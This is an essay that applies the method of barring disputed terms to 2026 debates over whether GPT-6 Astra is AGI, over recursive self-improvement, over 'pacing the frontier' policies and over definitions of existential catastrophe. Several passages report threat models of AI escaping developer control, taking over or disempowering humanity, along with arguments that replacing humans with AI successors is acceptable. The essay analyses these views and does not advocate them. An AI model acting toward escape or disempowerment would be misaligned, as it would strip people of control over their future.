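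Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, who wrote the reply in Nature with two others, complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Marcus published ten criteria for AGI and thought that Astra met one or two of them.

Huang had made a similar claim in March, but then he was working from a definition. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang answered "I think we've achieved AGI", and pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. It isn't clear whether he still had this definition in mind in September. If he had to announce Astra's arrival without using "AGI" and had no substitute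 for it, he would not be making any claim about what Astra can do. We can't use elimination to tell whether his dispute with Marcus is verbal until he says what he meant.

The best evidence in the dispute comes from ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that tests how well AI systems learn. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

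The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. In the standard harness, used for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. In that harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

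ARC Prize called this a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a top score would not prove AGI. Its reason is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

Later reports made Astra look more uneven. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* appeared after OpenAI had abandoned plans to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. It describes tests by an independent firm, Artificial Analysis, in which Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Astra also did worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents.

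### Several definitions, one system

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) explains why people can accept all these results and still reach different verdicts. He argues that the claim that a system is an AGI is incomplete without four further details, and he writes the full claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). Here A is the system, T is the family of tasks, μ gives the probability of meeting each task, Π measures performance, and B is the budget of time, memory, tools and other resources. One way to measure generality is to average the system's performance over the tasks, weighted by μ.

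Suppose a system scores 0.95 on exam-style problems and 0.40 on projects that last several days. If exam problems make up 90% of the tasks, its average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895. If they make up 30%, its average is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.565. Two people who weight the tasks differently could therefore agree on both scores and on a pass mark of 0.8, but disagree about whether the system is an AGI. The budget matters too, since Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model playing the same games with different budgets.

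Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined until someone supplies these details. That seems too strict for ordinary speech, because we understand "she is a fast runner" without knowing the distance. But when people supply different details without noticing, they are likely to have a verbal dispute.

Current definitions of AGI differ widely. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten broad abilities from a well-established theory of human cognition, adapt human tests to measure them, and give each ability a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Marcus is one of their co-authors, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of moving the goalposts by switching to these ten criteria, several of which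 look more like a description of superintelligence.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares this standard with Astra's scores of 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating business workflows. But OpenAI has not kept to one definition. TNW (2026) gives the company's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of AGI in an interview quoted by Windows Central that "we never defined that".

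The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, has a much stricter standard. It requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The verdicts below on how Astra fares against five of these standards are inferences from the evidence above, except the one for ARC Prize, which has stated its own position.

| Whose definition | What a system must do | Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI? |
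|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Show the broad competence that Turing had in mind, at a level we would accept as general intelligence in a person | Yes, since they thought that earlier models already qualified |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult across ten abilities | Undecided; the earlier GPT-5 scored 57% |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | Probably not, given its results on office tasks and workflows |
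| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Almost certainly not, since weakness in one occupation is enough to fail |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Not shown; it learned closed games efficiently, and ARC Prize doesn't claim more |

The psychologists' sense of "general intelligence" doesn't fit in the table, because it describes a group rather than an individual. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use the phrase for the common factor they extract from these correlations. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looks for the same pattern among language models. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in typical human studies.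 He concludes that, in strictly psychometric terms, AI models exhibit general intelligence.

A group of models could pass this test even if all of them were bad at everything, as long as those that did better on one task also did better on the others. Krakauer also warns that the correlations partly reflect when the models were built, since early models were bad at most things and later ones are good at most things. Nobody in the Nature exchange was arguing about these correlations, though his conclusion could easily be quoted as if they were.

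### What people still disagree about

Once we bar the term "AGI", the largest remaining question is how well these systems cope with unfamiliar tasks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' case on this question has weakened somewhat since February. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* scored GPT-5.5 at 0.43%. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness, and Astra has now scored 62.7% with the same harness. This is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that language models fail outside familiar material, but easier to reconcile with the claim that they fail when the goals are open-ended and the rules can change, conditions that the ARC-AGI-3 games don't test.

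People also disagree about reliability, though part of this disagreement may be verbal. Live Science reports that Astra's hallucination rate, roughly how often it presents false information as fact, was 4.2% in OpenAI's internal tests and 51% in Artificial Analysis's. These figures don't conflict if the testers asked different questions or counted different things as hallucinations. To find out whether they conflict, we would have to bar the word "hallucination" too, and ask how often Astra answers a particular set of questions wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Both sets of tests show a large improvement on Sol.

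People also disagree about how soon AI will replace workers. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra came out, Benjamin Todd says that to meet OpenAI's definition, an AI would have to be preferable to a human for almost any job, and that this clearly hasn't happened. But he thinks AI will be able to do a wide range of jobs by 2030 if AI companies' revenues keep growing at the current rate. Acemoglu's estimate suggests a much smaller effect. Both could be right if employers are slow to use the AI available to them, so a comparison of the two should separate what AI will be able to do from how firms will use it.

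The dangers depend more on particular abilities than on the label. Todd has a good reason to care about the human level. He thinks AI with a narrower range of abilities than ours would remain a tool, but AI that could do almost everything we can might act independently and even disempower humanity. It could also take over AI research and greatly speed it up. Other dangers arise sooner. Axios reports that Astra is the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Network defenders have to deal with this whether or not Astra is an AGI.

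People who agree that AGI has arrived may also disagree about what to do next. On the day of his announcement, Huang promised another 400,000 chips, while OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Some disputants seem to have no disagreement left once the term "AGI" is set aside. Brockman and ARC Prize are an example, at least going by what they said about Astra in September. OpenAI included praise from ARC Prize's president in its launch announcement, and both organisations accept the benchmark results. ARC Prize declines to call Astra an AGI because Astra has not shown that it can acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do, and Brockman didn't claim that it could.

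Chen and Todd also disagree about how to use the term "AGI" when it comes to the models of early 2026. Todd thought those models were superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all humans at others, such as managing projects that last more than a couple of days and learning from long experience. Chen and colleagues could accept his whole list of weaknesses, because their standard doesn't require a system to be free of them. Todd accepts that the models can win gold in the mathematics olympiad, and even says that readers can call one of them an AGI if they want to. But he objects that this would make AGI sound like less of a big deal, and he wants to warn people that true AGI will be much more disruptive.

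### When AGI will arrive

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. In July 2026, the list of AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 from its expert panel, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. All these forecasts predate Astra's results.

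The two Metaculus dates must differ mostly because the questions define general AI differently. The forecasts come from the same site at the same time, and from crowds of similar size that probably overlap. To count as weakly general, a system has to do well on a short list of tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The "first general AI system" has to pass a longer and more hostile Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. The same forecasters could consistently give both dates, so about four years of the spread need not reflect any disagreement about AI.

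The other gap, of roughly 17 years between October 2032 and 2050, is harder to interpret. The institute's standard is demanding mainly because of the word "every". Suppose AI had a 95% chance of outperforming the best professionals by 2035 in each of 100 occupations. If the outcomes were independent, its chance of doing so in all 100 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The true chance would be higher because the outcomes are not independent, since a better model would help in most occupations at once. But a single occupation in which AI lagged could still delay AGI for years after AI had taken over most office work. The Metaculus standard is harder in one respect, because it requires some physical skill.

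The condition about 2100 also makes the dates hard to compare. The institute's panel gave a median probability of 80% that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A forecaster who accepted both of the panel's figures would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Their unconditional median would therefore be later than 2050, and even further from Metaculus's date than the panel's conditional median is.

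The whole 17-year gap could in principle come from differences in what the two groups were asked. Someone could consistently expect a system to pass the Metaculus tests in 2032 and expect it to take until 2050 for AI to beat the best professionals in every office job. Most of the gap could instead come from differences between the groups themselves. The institute's experts might expect much slower progress than Metaculus users do, and give a late date for the Metaculus tests as well. One small piece of evidence supports the first explanation. The institute put the same question to superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and although they are quite a different group from the experts, their median was 2047, only three years from the experts' median.

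We can find out by asking both groups both questions on the same day, with the criteria written out and the term "AGI" left out. Suppose that Metaculus users gave 2045 for the institute's standard, under the same condition about 2100. Then about 12 of the 17 years would come from the difference between the questions, and the other five from a disagreement about how AI will develop. The institute's panel should answer the Metaculus question too, because its answers might give a different split. If the two groups still disagreed, they could look for the reason by forecasting when narrower events will happen, such as AI doing most of the work of accountants.

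Todd thinks people should talk about more precise milestones than AGI where possible. He gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research and development before 2029. The institute's panel could agree with that estimate and still not expect an AI that beats the best professionals in every office job until 2050. But they would have to doubt his further suggestion that automated research could lead to fully general AI soon afterwards.

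## Mixed cases: partly verbal disputes and agreement in words only

Todd's suggestion that automated research could soon lead to fully general AI relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. In 2026 experts appeared to disagree about whether this had begun. On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and reported in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Cunningham and others, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, judged that feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration.

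Anyone quoting the last two findings against Amodei would first need to check that all three statements are about the same thing.

### Three senses of one phrase

With Chalmers's subscripts we can separate three things that people call recursive self-improvement, or RSI:

- RSI1: AI does a growing share of AI research.
- RSI2: AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.
- RSI3: the process sustains its own acceleration.

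If Amodei meant RSI1, the other two statements don't contradict him, because Anthropic's finding concerns RSI2 and Cunningham and others were writing about RSI3. All three statements would be true of a laboratory where AI does 40% of the research this year, up from 10% last year, progress is 30% faster than it would be without AI, and each improvement in the AI leads to a smaller one.

AI could do much of the work of research without doubling its pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post from June, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Suppose that coding used to take 40% of a research project's time, that AI makes it eight times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. The project now needs 60% + 40%/8 = 65% of the original time, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding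 would only make it about 1.7 times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

Anthropic's use of the phrase seems to have shifted. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a blog post about the June article, explains that the company meant the point at which an AI system can autonomously design and develop its successor, and said "we are not there yet". Scientific American understood the phrase similarly. But Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) described a process in which AI systems build, test and improve themselves. A process can begin long before it reaches a particular point, so Anthropic could say "not yet" in June and its chief executive could say "starting" in September even if little had changed.

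In the RSI1 sense, the process had started years earlier. An older talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, said that AI was beginning to accelerate AI progress because developers were using models to write code, train other models and design chips. The speaker thought the effect was still minor.

But Amodei claimed more than this. Just before the sentence about recursive self-improvement, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. That claim is close to RSI2 and harder to reconcile with what his company reported ten days later. Both can be true if the speed-up was less than twofold, or if it was larger but too recent to count as sustained. If "drastically faster" meant a lasting speed-up of at least twofold, the two statements conflict, and separating the senses of "recursive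 self-improvement" won't change that.

By November Amodei was drawing distinctions himself. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes him complaining that people treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a binary when it is "a broad spectrum of activities". At one end, companies have for years used AI to filter data and make their chips more efficient. At the other, an AI builds its successor, which builds its own successor, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and says that AI can't do it yet but may be able to in the near future.

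Full RSI and RSI3 could each occur without the other. An AI could build its successors unaided and still make slower and slower progress, for example because it had too few chips for its experiments. Progress could also sustain its own acceleration while people approved every step. People who worry about losing control have reason to care about both, but evidence that one is close is not necessarily evidence about the other.

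### How much each gain adds

A simple model shows what RSI3 requires. Suppose researchers find a technique that makes AI better by a certain amount. The better AI then helps them find a further gain, g times as large as the first. That leads to another gain, g times as large as the second, and so on. Measured in units of the first gain, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + …

If g is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − g). With g = 0.5 the total is 2, so the feedback doubles the value of the original technique and then fades away. With g = 0.9 the total is 10. If g is 1 or more, the total has no limit. At exactly 1, every gain is as large as the one before, so progress speeds up only if the gains come closer together. Above 1, the gains keep growing. These values of g are illustrations, not anyone's estimates.

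The model helps explain why well-informed people can disagree so much. After three gains, the total is 2.71 if g is 0.9 and 3.31 if g is 1.1. A company with only rough measurements of its own progress might not tell these apart, although in the first case the total will never exceed 10 and in the second it will grow without limit.

In reality g would change over time. It might fall as researchers used up the easy ideas or ran short of chips, or rise as AI took over more of the work. So g could stay above 1 for a while and then drop. *The AI explosion might never happen*, an older LessWrong post, discusses an estimate of this kind by Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve. He guessed that a runaway phase in software, if it happened at all, would last for two to three orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 to 1,000). The post argues that such a phase is possible but not inevitable.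 The model also leaves out time. Ten units of progress in a year would be much more dangerous than ten units in thirty years.

### Who thinks the feedback is strong

If we bar the term "recursive self-improvement", people can still disagree about how large g is and how it will change. They rarely state their views in terms of g, so we have to infer their estimates from their predictions.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, seems to expect a high value soon. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano predicts very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Many people were reconsidering their forecasts at the time because of a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, though Mowshowitz also mentions many sceptics. Amodei is less definite and thinks that the process "could outrun our ability to understand and control these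 systems" if nobody checks it. Cunningham and others say that the feedback isn't strong enough to sustain itself, which in effect puts the current value below 1.

Anthropic's published evidence is mostly about how much AI can do. In June, it said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that the length of task AI can reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%.

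These results make a low g less likely than it would be if AI could only finish lines of code. But someone had already chosen the tasks, and Anthropic says that judging what is worth investigating, or "research taste", is still among the hardest things for AI. Noahpinion sees signs of fast improvement there too, though the evidence is less clear, and doesn't think the data show when AI will fully automate research. None of these figures directly measures how much a better model contributes to the next one.

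To estimate g, a company would have to measure how much faster it improves its models when it has a better one to work with. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI released figures over time for the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly they predict text, and suggested using them to track progress. These might help, because a sudden improvement in the trend would show that progress had accelerated. But it wouldn't show that AI was the cause, since the company might also have bought more chips or hired more people.

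Cunningham and others wrote "currently", and Christiano is talking about the coming year, so both could be right. They could agree that g is below 1 now and disagree about whether it will pass 1 in 2027. On the repaired version of Chalmers's test, a disagreement about g can be part of a dispute over whether recursive self-improvement is happening, because if both sides came to believe that g was already above 1, both would say that it was happening, whichever sense they had in mind. The dispute is therefore partly verbal for people who disagree about g. It would be wholly verbal for two people who agreed about g, about how much research AI does and about how much faster progress has become.

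### An agreement between rivals

Amodei's September essay also produced an unusual agreement. He argued that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and called this pacing the frontier, where the frontier means the most capable models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes the responses. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", with details still to work out.

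This may be an example of verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence but disagree about the substance. Leicht suspects something like this in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). He takes pacing to mean choosing how fast AI development proceeds, and says nobody knows what that would mean in practice. To find out how much the four men agree, we can bar the phrase "pace the frontier" and ask them who should slow what, by how much, and whether they would do it alone.

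Amodei, Altman and Brockman don't all want to slow the same thing. Amodei said in September that he did not want to halt training, but that companies should take adequate time to make their models safe while outside evaluators confirmed that they had. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law that would include speed limits to prevent full RSI. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Companies could approach such a limit as fast as they liked, whereas a speed limit would let AI eventually become as capable as anyone wanted.

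Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* summarises proposals that Musk and Hassabis had made in July. Musk wanted competitors to review one another's models before release. Hassabis wanted an industry-wide standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Either proposal could delay a release without slowing the research behind it.

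Outside the four companies, opinions vary even more. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao 2026) supports pacing under the slogan "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A person could accept that slogan and hope pacing will get us to powerful AI sooner. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Jeremy Howard suggested that the laboratory with the top model should stop using it for frontier research, while everyone else kept access to it. The leader would then stop advancing as the others caught up. Howard doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement himself, but he was arguing that Anthropic, which says it wants to, had chosen the opposite policy.

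### Fourteen days or many years

In a September essay, Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. In November he proposed a law to stop companies from using a much more capable new model to improve future ones for an initial 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would wait 14 days. It had also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would also let regulators block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, but that he gave no values for the thresholds.

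Häggström, a mathematician who wants companies to stop building such systems, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that it will take six more generations for AI to escape Anthropic's control, and that no progress happens during the waiting periods. The rule would then delay the escape by 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the same assumptions, the proposed legal minimum would delay it by 360 to 540 days, which at least approaches the year or two that Amodei asked for.

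Both results probably overstate the rule's effect, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make research 20% faster, then 14 days of work with the old model would have taken 14/1.2 = 11.7 days with the new one, so the rule delays research by only 2.3 days. If the new model would double the pace, the delay is seven days. Anthropic found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace, which suggests that the delay is currently less than a week per model. People who disagree about how much AI speeds up research will therefore disagree about what the rule achieves, even if they agree on every word of it.

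Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants far more time, because he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks this would require an international agreement, since the American lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Both could sign a statement in favour of slowing down, but they disagree about whether to stop, for how long, and how much depends on China.

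### What each of them promised

They also differ over what a company should do alone. Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait and the six-week delay without waiting for its rivals. In September it had already committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company and check its safety practices. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions similar to those of internal risk teams. Amodei wants the law to impose the longer waiting period on everyone. Häggström objects that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

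Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Mowshowitz says OpenAI has since announced that it will allow "at least some form" of them. Musk and Hassabis gave their support, but the reports of their endorsements mention no new commitment from either. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's statement nor Musk's fully endorses Amodei's plan.

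Some critics doubt that even Anthropic has slowed down much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders never saw the original date for the training run and can't check the 14-day rule, which exempts safety research as the company defines it. Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn. It had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before its shares began trading. The blog concedes that this disclosure counts partly in the company's favour, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators might answer the complaint about the 14-day rule if they can see which projects use which model and publish what they find.

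The four men still agree on more than words. Even without the word "pace", all four could probably accept that developers shouldn't make models more capable much faster than they can make them safe. Anyone who thinks companies should build as fast as they can would reject this. Amodei himself thought in 2023 that slowing down made little sense, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. So the four share a vague principle but disagree about how to apply it.

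### In defence of vague agreements

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges often agree on how to decide a case although they disagree about the deeper principles that justify the decision. He argued that people can be right to leave such disagreements unresolved. If judges had to settle the theory first, they might never decide anything. They also show one another respect by not forcing a quarrel over fundamental beliefs, and they leave room to change their minds later.

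*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, fits this description well. In it, 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down, and didn't have to agree on when to use it. Their comments give different reasons for signing. One signatory thinks society may not be ready for the speed of progress, another stresses cyberattacks, and a third warns that the plan works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. They can all support research into the tools without settling which of them is right.

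The four executives' agreement is almost the reverse, because they accept a general principle but disagree about what to do. Sunstein recognised agreements of this kind too, and noted that they are common in constitutions, where people who would disagree about particular cases can agree to protect freedom of speech and leave the cases to others. But he was mainly defending agreement on particular decisions, and his reasons support agreement on a slogan less well. A verdict settles who has won, whereas executives can agree to pace the frontier without deciding whether anyone will train a model later than planned.

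The shared wording did have some practical use. Altman matched one of Amodei's commitments on the same day, which he might not have done if Amodei had insisted on the whole plan. The wording also gave critics a standard to hold the companies to. Mowshowitz asks in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* what concrete steps companies are taking now, and they can't easily dismiss the question because they have said steps are necessary.

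But Leicht thinks the vagueness of "pacing" will do more harm as politicians take up the idea. As long as nobody knows what it means, opponents will accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters will claim benefits that their policies wouldn't deliver. He expects governments to try some form of pacing soon, and fears that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. A constitution can leave difficult cases open because courts will decide them later, but pacing would need something like the agency that Amodei proposes, with the power to lengthen waiting periods and set capability thresholds, and a legislature would have to create it.

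A bill would also have to say what companies must delay and for how long. Legislators could agree on 60 days for different reasons, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein thought most valuable, but they couldn't enforce "an adequate time" until someone decided how long that was. How long they have to decide depends on g. If g is well below 1, they can begin with vague principles and add the details over several years. If g is about to pass 1, as Christiano's forecast suggests, the details may come too late to matter.

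## Existential catastrophe and the concepts that cannot be eliminated

Most people who want to slow AI down hope to prevent an existential catastrophe, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. The narrowest definition includes only human extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk more broadly, as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which includes extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a dystopia they can never escape.

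The broader definitions don't automatically cover everything the narrow one does. Suppose AI systems killed everyone and then settled the galaxy. Humanity would be extinct, but Earth-originating intelligent life would survive in the AI systems. On Bostrom's definition, this is a catastrophe only if what they went on to do was much less desirable than what might have happened. Ord uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent we give rise to. Both definitions therefore allow for a future without human beings that is not a catastrophe. To apply them to a particular future, we have to judge how good it would be.

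### One forecast, three probabilities of doom

People who discuss AI risk often ask one another for their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. Suppose that Leila and Tomas have the same forecast of what AI will eventually lead to:

- Extinction (3%). AI kills everyone and nothing of value takes our place.
- Disempowerment (12%). People live on in comfort, but AI systems make all the important decisions and people can never take back control.
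- Replacement (10%). Over several generations people have fewer and fewer children, and willingly leave the world to AI successors who are conscious and lead excellent lives.
- Other outcomes (75%). People survive and stay in charge.

If a journalist asks them for their p(doom), they could answer 3% if "doom" covers only the first outcome, 15% if it also covers disempowerment, and 25% if it covers replacement as well. Someone who took "human extinction" literally would say 13%, because humans also die out in the replacement outcome.

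The journalist might try to prevent confusion by giving them both Ord's definition, but this wouldn't be enough. Leila thinks the successors would fulfil humanity's potential as well as people could, so she doesn't count replacement as a catastrophe and says 15%. Tomas thinks most of what is worth hoping for is a future for human beings, so he says 25%. A friend who saw little wrong with a comfortable life under AI control might say 3%. All three could fully understand Ord's definition and agree on how likely each outcome is.

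To find out whether Leila and Tomas have a merely verbal dispute, we can bar the words "doom", "catastrophe" and their synonyms. If Tomas uses "doom" for any future without people, and agrees with Leila that the successors' world would be just as good as ours, they have nothing left to dispute. But Tomas as I have described him can still say that replacement would be a terrible loss, and Leila can still deny it.

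### Would replacement be a loss?

Derek Shiller gives one of the strongest arguments on Leila's side in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He begins with the modest principle that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so takes comparatively little sacrifice. He then supposes that we will be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose, so we could make them happier and kinder than people, and less prone to disease and despair. The planet's limited resources would do more good supporting these beings than supporting more humans. Shiller concludes that we should bring about our own extinction and leave the planet to them. This wouldn't require killing anyone, because people could stop having children, and children who are never conceived aren't deprived of their lives.

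Tomas could reply that humans are better than any machine, but he has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on this. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G.A. Cohen argued that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep that particular thing, as well as a reason to have as much value as possible. A museum that burned a Vermeer to make room for a slightly better painting would own a more valuable collection, but it would have treated the Vermeer as a mere container for value. If humanity is valuable in this way, something would be lost if it were replaced, even by somewhat better successors.

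Shiller can't easily answer Cohen's argument by describing even happier successors, because it is meant to apply even if they are better. But Cohen thought that the reason to keep existing valuable things could be outweighed. If the successors' lives were a thousand times better than ours, someone who accepted his argument might still side with Shiller, while feeling that the world had lost something. Cohen was also talking about things that already exist, so his argument fits humanity as a whole, with its languages and traditions, better than particular people who haven't been born yet.

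The disempowerment outcome raises a similar question about control. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick argued that only desirable consciousness is good in itself. If he was right, losing control matters only if it makes someone's experience worse, and by assumption people in this outcome are comfortable. Philip Pettit gives a reason to object anyway in *Republicanism* (1997), where he argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave depends on his goodwill. People whom AI treated well but could mistreat at any time would be in the same position, and in this outcome they would be in it permanently.

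### Why better forecasts don't settle it

Leila and Tomas can agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a government is considering a research programme that would cut the chance of extinction from 3% to 1%. It would also make AI systems so admirable that the chance of replacement would rise from 10% to 20%. The chance of disempowerment would stay the same, and the chance of the other outcomes would fall from 75% to 67%.

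We can measure losses on a scale on which the other outcomes count as 0, extinction as 1 and replacement as *r*. The programme changes the expected loss by

−0.02 × 1 + 0.10 × *r*

The programme leaves the expected loss unchanged when *r* is 0.2. Anyone who judges policies by expected loss and thinks that replacement would be more than a fifth as bad as extinction should therefore oppose it. Leila's *r* is 0, so she expects the programme to reduce the loss by 0.02. If Tomas's *r* is 0.5, he expects it to increase the loss by 0.03.

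Better evidence about AI might still lead them to agree about the programme. If the evidence showed that the programme would raise the chance of replacement by only one percentage point, both would support it. But *r* would not change, so they would disagree again about the next policy that made replacement much more likely.

Some disagreements about *r* are partly factual. People who dislike the idea of AI successors often doubt that the successors would be conscious, and Shiller's argument would lose most of its force if they weren't. To separate this doubt from the disagreement about value, I stipulated that Leila and Tomas's successors are conscious.

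### From "loss" to "ought"

If we also bar the word "loss", we can use subscripts to separate two things that Leila and Tomas might mean by it. A change is a *loss1* if it leaves the world with less welfare, and a *loss2* if something valuable that used to exist is gone. They agree that replacement would be a loss2 but not a loss1. They can still disagree about whether a loss2 makes the future worse.

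If we then bar "worse", "good" and "value", Tomas can still say that people ought to prevent replacement, and Leila can still say that they ought to allow it. If we also bar "ought", "should", "right" and "reason", we can try subscripts again. Let *ought1* apply to whatever produces the most welfare, and *ought2* to whatever best preserves the valuable things that already exist. Tomas and Leila agree that people ought1 to allow replacement and ought2 to prevent it, and neither can now say anything that the other denies.

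By the ordinary rule, this would make their dispute wholly verbal. That is hard to believe, since they have been arguing about whether humanity should come to an end. Chalmers describes the same problem in an older dispute, in which a Kantian thinks an act is right if it has a certain property to do with duty, and a consequentialist thinks it is right if it has certain consequences. Without moral words, they may agree about everything they can still say. Chalmers thinks they still disagree but have no words left to express the disagreement, which he calls vocabulary exhaustion.

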